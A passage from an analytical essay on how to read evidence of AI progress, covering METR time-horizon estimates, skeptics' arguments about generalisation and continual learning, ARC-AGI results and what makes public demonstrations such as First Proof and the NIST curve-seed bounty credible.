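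The choice of statistical analysis also affects results more as models fail fewer of the tasks. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but had less effect on earlier models. Changing the tasks has affected the estimates less than a skeptic might expect. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks, the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

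METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on them, because timing one person on a month-long task takes a month of that person's work.

More long tasks would not settle how much more capable an AI becomes when its horizon doubles. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty could also change for tasks longer than those in the data. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure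 of AI has equal steps in the way a thermometer does.

### Which people set the standard?

METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task without the background knowledge an employee would have. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. It advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor.

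Other features of METR's method lower its time horizons. For example, METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who got stuck. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

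The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the rate of growth stays the same. The rate would change if the error grew with task length. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

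In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results should not change anyone's mind. That goes too far, because Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon is about 180 times GPT-4's, and an error of a factor of 2.3 in how long the tasks take humans cannot produce such a difference. Witkin has a stronger objection to people who share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, since the graph measures performance on a particular kind of software task.

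### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, but most jobs are less tidy. METR agrees, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

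Data from inside the companies show how much this can matter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined agents' performance in the company's own research. They completed 46% of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The tasks they can complete with 80% success are much shorter. Naam's reconstruction puts the best models' 80% horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

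The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from an index of many benchmarks, not a METR measurement. METR's measured 80% horizon for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was just over three hours, about 15 times OpenAI's internal figure. That is still a large gap, though the two figures are for different companies' models.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as given. Suppose 15% of the tasks delegated to the AI in the earlier example are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all its tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 24 minutes to about 5, while its 50% horizon falls only from 120 minutes to about 80. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. A very short 80% horizon can therefore exaggerate an AI's weakness. But a good employee will often notice that a task is impossible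 and ask for a different one, and this is one of the skills that METR's clean tasks don't test.

METR's November update tried to measure judgment more directly. In one test, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

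Keeping such tasks private would stop the answers from leaking, and independent testers could publish failures as well as successes. But someone still has to decide what counts as a useful evaluation or a good argument, and experts may disagree. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

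## Do current AI systems lack an ability that more training cannot supply?

Many skeptics accept that AI's test scores are rising and still think that today's systems lack something general intelligence requires. They may mean any of three things:

1. Current systems don't have the ability. A fair test that they fail is evidence for this.
2. Scaling won't supply it. Scaling means training bigger models of the same kind on more data, so the evidence to look for is whether the failure persists as models grow.
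3. No method likely to arrive soon will supply it. Nobody can test methods that don't exist yet, so the main evidence is how long earlier gaps lasted.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of respondents, mostly AI researchers, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who agrees with them about scaling could still expect a better method next year.

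### Reasoning beyond the training data

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading AI, are reliable only on cases that resemble their training examples. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it got the last digit wrong. Marcus concluded that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules as well as learned patterns. In a March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that making networks bigger would not make them trustworthy.

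The best-known evidence for this view is a paper Apple released in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023. The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on easy puzzles but did better on harder ones. Past a certain difficulty, both failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped.

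The first widely read rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came from Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen objected that the models had to print every move, and that the 32,767 moves in a 15-disk solution exceeded their output limits. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they could write one. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen later described the paper as partly a joke and admitted that it contained mistakes, but the unsolvable puzzles were a real flaw in Apple's study.

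Output limits can't explain why models failed the Tower of Hanoi at around ten disks, because the 1,023 moves required fit easily within those limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication, found that models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed, but still went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks.

Apple's result is therefore decent evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure without tools. It is weak evidence about scaling, because the study did not test whether the failure persisted in successively larger models, and even weaker evidence about new methods. In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described a way around the failure that needed no new training. The researchers split a 20-disk puzzle among many copies of a small model,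 told each copy how to choose a single move, and had the copies vote. This system made more than a million moves without a mistake, although people had designed the scheme and the model only had to follow it.

Marcus's prediction about networks working alone has become hard to test, because the best systems now combine networks with other tools. They write and run programs and use proof checkers, which is close to the hybrid of networks and symbols he recommended. He can count this as a success for his view, but in many of these systems the network itself writes the symbolic part, which is a much smaller change than replacing the network.

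### Knowledge of the physical world

LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models learn too little about how the world works because most of that knowledge is not in text. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table. If you push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.

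That was a bad example, but a model can describe what happens to an object on a table and still be unable to control a robot's hand. LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, receives about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model in early 2024. The comparison probably overstates the importance of vision, since much of what a child sees is repetitive and people born blind also learn how objects behave.

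Another of LeCun's arguments, from 2023, concerns errors that build up. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With a per-token error rate *e* of 0.1%, the chance of making no mistakes is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. But the chance falls to 50% at a length of roughly 0.69/*e* tokens, so halving the error rate doubles that length. The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on length as long as the error rate keeps falling. It also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, whereas reasoning models often correct their mistakes.

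LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which is trying to build AI that learns by predicting events in the world instead of the next word. He is betting that scaling language models won't be enough and that another method will be. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 provide little evidence about whether he is right, because proving a theorem doesn't require a model to predict physical events.

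### Learning a new skill from a few examples

Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency at acquiring new skills. In a comparison reported by The Decoder, skill is like driving on existing roads and intelligence is like building new ones. By this definition, a model could have thousands of skills and still not be very intelligent if it needed enormous amounts of data to learn them.

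In 2019 Chollet published a test of this, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Memorised answers are little help because every puzzle has a different rule. For years the results fitted his view. Scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). Models improved greatly at other things in those four years, so the low scores were good evidence that the scaling of the time was not supplying the ability.

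In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up a $1 million competition to find out whether AGI needs new ideas. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year, according to ARC Prize (2024), which runs the competition. In December, OpenAI's o3 scored far higher. Chollet said it could adapt to new tasks in a way not seen in earlier GPT models.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. A year later, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

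| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power |
| Spring 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 1–2% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |
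| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with OpenAI's memory features |

Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the companies' models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December results but not the earlier years' scores.

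### How ARC-AGI-3 fell in six months

To get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, an AI must finish every level in no more actions than a typical person needs. An AI that finishes levels by trying everything scores badly. In the spring of 2026, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts and found recurring mistakes. One was that a model would learn the local effect of an action but misunderstand the game as a whole.

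When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score scandalous for a model that could refute a mathematical conjecture. Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate harness, which had Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to the model, although some of the gain came from rerunning games with weaker results, and developers could study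 the public games in advance.

GPT-6 Astra then came out in September. Many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra had OpenAI's memory features and Sol did not. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. With the memory features, it scored 96.7% even with OpenAI's reasoning effort set to "none".

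The organisers had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI systems. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with the memory features used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote itself notes in a compact notation it had invented for tracking objects and planning moves. The people in the comparison were members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles.

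In late 2025, Chollet still wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" (*Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, abstract). ARC Prize summed up that year's competition with "New ideas still needed." After Astra's result, *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) reported that Chollet thought progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and now expected AGI sooner. He and his colleagues do not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

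AI took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, eleven months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. This is strong evidence against the view that no near-term method could learn unfamiliar rules from little experience. It is weaker evidence that the next gap will close as fast. By the end of 2024, at least seven start-ups had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI and several large companies had their own projects, so some of the speed came from people working on this particular test. Specialised systems can also do surprisingly well. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

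The winning methods don't clearly favour either scaling or new ideas. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program without a neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. Combined with the previous year's winning network, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which supports Marcus's case for hybrids. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports far higher scores using an open language model, with 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts and save confirmed rules and useful scripts in files. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough.

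### Learning on the job

Patel's argument concerns learning over months. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten, but he was more bothered that, unlike his human editors, they did not improve with practice.

Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake, writing down what went wrong, and handing the notes to the next student, who has never played. Models pick up a user's preferences during a session but lose them when it ends, and a written summary saves only some of what they learned. Patel found that a coding assistant would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

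Patel drew testable conclusions. If AI progress stopped that day, he thought, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. So he thought AI lacked the ability and that adding it would be hard but possible.

The replies to the essay mostly disputed how hard it would be to make models learn on the job. An *AI 2027* co-author gave even odds that models would do so by the end of 2028, and expected companies to start crudely, for example by retraining a model on its recent work every week and later every day. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued that people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models were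 worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree and saw models improving on both. He also suspected that ordinary retraining could already handle Patel's podcast tasks and that nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

A difference of degree can still matter a great deal. A reader of Astral Codex Ten considered an assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person. If a colleague needs to be shown a task five or ten times, the assistant would need to be shown it 500 to 1,000 times, and few employers would bother.

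By December 2025 Patel had added another argument, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). Companies were paying to train models in individual skills such as using Excel. He argued that this spending was pointless if models would soon learn such skills for themselves, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't. This overlooks that a company can train a model once and then run millions of copies, so the training may pay for itself even if it is obsolete in two years. In the same month he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that learning on the job would arrive gradually, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

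Patel's tax forecast has two years left. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows the model filling in Form 1040, the main American income tax return. Filling in the form is the last step of the work Patel described, after somebody has chased the invoices, found the receipts and decided which expenses count.

Current AI systems still seem unable to learn on the job. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, notes that Astra discards the notation it invents for one task and cannot build on it in the next. It also describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved requests for time off indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in four months. A single shop proves little about AI, but these are mistakes of judgment, which METR's tidy tasks would probably not reveal.

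In November 2026 Patel still thought that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities. He said a key difference between people and current AI was how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 casts some doubt on that example, though a commercial video game is much longer and more varied than a small grid puzzle. Patel has changed his mind about how long the gap will last, because he now expects AI research done by AI to close it.

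### Is a new approach needed?

Optimists answer all these arguments by pointing to abilities that neural networks supposedly lacked and later gained. Patel points out that developers first worked out reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and that the same models then proved useful in many other fields. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, and that much of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text.

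The AI researcher Steven Byrnes offers the most direct reply to this history, in an argument that readers debated on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that a system trained to imitate people cannot turn into one that keeps learning indefinitely, because it copies the results of human learning but not the learning itself. If he is right, a long record of improvement at imitation is no evidence that continual learning is near. Other readers objected that developers already train models by trial and error as well as by imitation, and that they freeze models before release largely for practical reasons. For example, a company whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again whenever the developer replaced the underlying model. Byrnes's argument does not rule out that a modified form of training could work, although he doubts it.

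Skeptics also reply that solving short problems has exposed harder ones, which require learning and judgment over weeks or months. Some skeptics named these gaps well before Astra appeared, so it would be unfair for optimists to suspect them of changing their criteria afterward. Patel did so in June 2025. That October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was still a decade away, and Willison quotes him as saying that AI agents could not yet do the work of an employee or intern. In November, another OpenAI co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

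The disagreement about new approaches is partly about what counts as new. OpenAI built o3 by adding large-scale reinforcement learning to a language model. People who call that a new approach can say Chollet was right about scaling, since pretraining alone had left GPT-4o at 5%, while people who call it an extension of the old approach can say the old approach was enough. Either way, o3 scored 75.7% seven months after GPT-4o's release.

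## When does a public demonstration make a claim credible?

Most people learn about new AI abilities from public demonstrations, not benchmark tables. A company might post a video of its model at work or announce that the model has solved a hard problem. The less likely the demonstration would have been if the model lacked the claimed ability, the more credible it makes the claim.

Suppose a company would announce a breakthrough with probability 0.9 if it had made one, and with probability 0.6 if it had not, because it had misread its results or wanted attention. The announcement's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Suppose instead that the company publishes a proof that a computer can check line by line, which it would manage with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. That ratio is 90. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave the claim a 10% chance should move to about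 14% after the announcement, or to about 91% after the checked proof.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a demonstration is stronger evidence when a false success is less likely. Nearly all the difference comes from lowering that chance from 0.6 to 0.01. Raising the 0.9 would add almost nothing, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A more spectacular video is therefore better evidence only if it would also have been harder to make without the ability.

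How strongly a demonstration supports a claim also depends on the exact claim. A checked proof is nearly conclusive evidence that a theorem is true, but much weaker evidence that an AI found the proof alone, since a mathematician's proof would pass the same check.

### Staging, selection and hidden help

Researchers studied technology demonstrations well before chatbots. The sociologist Claude Rosental, in *The Demonstration Society*, treats them as a way to persuade people as well as to prove something. Wally Smith's article *Theatre of Use* (2009) compares a product demonstration to a play in which the presenter plays a user. The presenter usually also writes the script, and can choose a scene that suits the product and cut the pauses and failures, so an audience may overestimate the product even if nobody has lied.

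The choice of task can make a demonstration misleading even when nothing is edited. Suppose a weak AI solves 5% of problems of some kind and a strong one solves 50%. If a company names a single problem beforehand, success is ten times as likely with the strong AI. If it quietly tries 60 problems and announces whatever works, the weak AI has a 95% chance of at least one success, and the strong AI is only about 1.05 times as likely to have one.

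Human help is hard to see in a public demonstration. Someone may hint at a promising method, point out a mistake or pick the best of several answers, and the final answer will look the same as one the AI produced unaided.

### Two claims that fell apart

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which a voice seemed to comment live on what a person was drawing and doing. The model had actually received still images and written prompts. It recognised a game of rock, paper, scissors after being shown all three hand gestures together, with a hint that they were part of a game. Google said in the video's description that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, and a separate post gave the prompts, but someone who only watched the video would have learned none of this.

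Gemini's answers in Google's edited demo video were real, so the video was fair evidence that Gemini could interpret pictures. It was almost no evidence that Gemini could follow live video and speech, because Google could have made the same video even if Gemini lacked that ability. The editing didn't show that the ability was far off, either. By the end of 2024, both Google and OpenAI offered AI that could talk with users about live video.

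A claim can mislead even when nothing was staged. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them. The website listed the problems as "open", which meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

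GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but it would have found the ten solutions whether or not it could prove anything new. The solutions were therefore almost no evidence that it could, which is what people had taken the claim to mean.

A discredited demonstration also makes the company's next announcement weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks the company would be 90% likely to announce a capability it had and 30% likely to announce one it lacked. An announcement would then triple their odds that the claim is true. After being misled, they might raise the 30% to 60%, and the next announcement would multiply their odds by only 1.5. They would have no new reason to doubt a checked proof, because the check does not depend on the company's honesty.

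By 2026 AI was solving Erdős problems that really were open, and Bloom helped design a stricter test. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, start from four weaknesses that the mathematician Terence Tao had found in the evidence: companies announce successes but not failures, they often leave out the cost, outsiders cannot tell how much people helped, and the solution may partly exist in the literature. They add that nobody had systematically compared models on the same problems.

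Bloom chose 68 of the problems from 652 that were open in August 2026, based on interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the true cost was $405, so *FrontierMath Erdős* does not count it. The design addresses every weakness on the list except overlap with the literature, which can be hard to judge even after a problem is solved.

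### First Proof

Mathematicians ran the most thorough series of public tests in 2026. In February, eleven of them posted ten questions from their own unpublished research. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). The mathematicians posted the answers in encrypted form and released the key about a week later, so no AI could look the answers up and nobody could quietly change them after seeing the submissions. They took no funding. They declined to call the exercise a benchmark because it had too few questions and no formal grading scheme.

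The organisers first tried the questions on the best public models. The models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct (Howlett, 2026, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. For another question, an archived copy of its author's website contained a sketch of the proof, but the models still could not fill in the gaps.

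OpenAI entered an unreleased model and at first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably right. It dropped one from that count after the organisers published their commentary. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) discloses that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts at some problems. Google's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six, and Google said that nobody had intervened.

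Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the two companies together solved perhaps eight problems, while everyone using public models solved three. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had better models, better software around them, or undisclosed human help. The mathematician Daniel Litt was impressed by the score but said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

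For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each system had to use publicly available models, received the ten problems once, and had 24 hours to answer without further contact. Thirty experts refereed the proofs under randomly assigned animal names, two or three to each proof. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The mathematician Jeremy Avigad, quoted in *Nature*, called the new round "more controlled and systematic".

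Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four systems. The best system got "six or seven" basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. These scores probably understate how often AI can prove a typical result of this kind, because the organisers first tested the problems on several leading models and kept only ones that those models failed to solve.

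The time people needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. One system found a new approach to a question about random processes that had taken its authors four to five weeks. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks of part-time work.

Each contributor also wrote down beforehand what would be novel or difficult about a solution. Richard Schwartz had adapted his problem from a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had proved after about four years of work. He predicted that an AI would have to either find its own proof or translate his, and wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof, and two of them never cited it. Because Schwartz had written down his standard beforehand, he could not adjust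 it to fit the results. By that standard, translating his proof was an achievement, but a smaller one than finding a new proof.

In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on problems whose proofs could run to twelve pages, up from eight in June. It introduced negative marks so that a wrong proof would score lower than no submission.

| Round | Who ran the AI | Who judged the proofs | Best single system | Solved by at least one |
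|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Entrants | Mathematicians, informally | About 6 of 10 | About 8 of 10 |
| June 2026 | Organisers | 30 referees | 6 or 7 | 7 |
| October 2026 | Organisers | 30 referees | 9 | 10 |

ProofCouncil, the winner in October, came from a mostly academic team. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five models that ProofCouncil could use, including Astra. On its own, Astra solved seven problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the remaining scores. MerLean, also built on OpenAI's models, solved four problems, and a system using a freely downloadable model solved none. Anthropic's Siege solved three of the five problems it attempted and declined to answer the other five.

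ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. That alone would be weak evidence of progress, because the problems were different. An AI with a 60% chance of solving each problem would often have scores that differ by two between sets of ten. But this time the proofs could also be longer, and both systems cost much less to run.

### Where the seeds came from

The other kind of strong demonstration is an answer that anyone can check in minutes. Many websites use elliptic-curve cryptography to prove that they are genuine. The US standard for it, adopted in 2000, includes curves built from long numbers called seeds. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people feared it had chosen them to make the curves weak. The best available account was that Jerry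 Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds by scrambling joke sentences about deserving a raise, then forgotten the sentences.

In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for an explanation of five of the NIST elliptic curve seeds. He published the five numbers in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* and promised half the money for the first one explained and half for all five. People could use any method to find the answer, which he expected to be a set of English phrases.

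Three years later an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the story about the sentences. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds had come from a standard random number generator started from the computer's clock.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes checking the claim with his own program. If the generator starts at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd candidate it produces is the seed of the most widely used curve. He found matching times for the other four seeds and paid the full bounty, although the answer contradicted his initial theory.

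Coincidence cannot explain the match. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even with sixteen usable candidates per second, the method could produce only about a billion (2³⁰) seeds. A seed has 160 binary digits, so 2¹⁶⁰ seeds are possible. The chance that a wrong explanation would reproduce a single published seed is therefore about 1 in 10³⁹ (2³⁰/2¹⁶⁰), and this one reproduced all five. Valsorda still cannot explain why about half of the usable candidates never appeared in the standards, but this does not weaken the match.

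The same calculation shows the NSA had very little room to choose. Valsorda concludes that the agency could not have used the one technique researchers had proposed for hiding a weakness in the seeds, because that technique needs far more than 2³⁰ options.

His check proves where the seeds came from, but not who worked it out. Ten Anthropic employees claimed the bounty, and his program would have given the same output if they had solved the puzzle themselves. The evidence for Claude's part is Anthropic's account, which is more believable because earlier human searches failed, but a skeptic who fully accepts the answer may still want to see the transcript.

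### What makes a demonstration stronger

Five features of these cases lower the chance of a false success. Outsiders choose the task, so the company cannot search for one that its model happens to do well. Someone decides in advance what counts as success, as Valsorda did by publishing the seeds. The demonstrators report every attempt, disclose the cost and any human help, and produce a result that anyone can check.

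An open check establishes that the result is right, while the other features help to show that the AI produced it and how often it could do so again. The seeds give the strongest possible evidence that the result is right, but fairly weak evidence on the other two points. First Proof's later rounds control the conditions closely, but they depend on scarce experts to judge whether the results are right.

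Reporting every attempt can greatly change how a result looks. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. Adamczewski and Bloom's controlled test gave 3% for a different model on a harder selection. The two figures are close enough that OpenAI's count looks plausible once readers know how many problems it posed.

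Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof in Lean. Such a proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues also point out that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so the release is much better evidence about the theorems than about how the model found them.

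Strict test conditions can exclude the most capable systems. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that First Proof's organisers turned down offers to test a company's most advanced internal model in June. OpenAI's unreleased model had solved about five problems in February with some human help, and its public model solved five different ones in June without any. The looser February demonstration gave a roughly accurate picture of what AI could do, four months before the stricter test. Someone who waits for controlled tests will make fewer mistakes about AI's abilities but will tend to learn of them late.

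### What a perfect demonstration leaves open

Tao's lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), deliberately hedges the claim that AI can do research mathematics: *some* tools, at *some* expense and with *some* supervision, will manage *some* tasks in *some* fields at *some* rate of success. One flawless demonstration shows that these quantities are above zero, but people who forecast the effects of AI need to know how large they are.

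Measuring reliability takes many trials. An AI that succeeds 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of solving ten problems in a row, so even a perfect score in a round of First Proof would not rule out failure on a quarter of similar problems. That failure rate is serious for someone who cannot check the answers. Astra's three failures in October were finished papers, and it took experts to find their faults.

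Astra attempted all ten October problems for $36, while ProofCouncil spent $1,888, about 52 times as much, and solved two more. Neither figure includes the two days thirty specialists spent judging the results. A company using such proofs would also have to pay for checking, unless the AI wrote them in a form a computer could verify.

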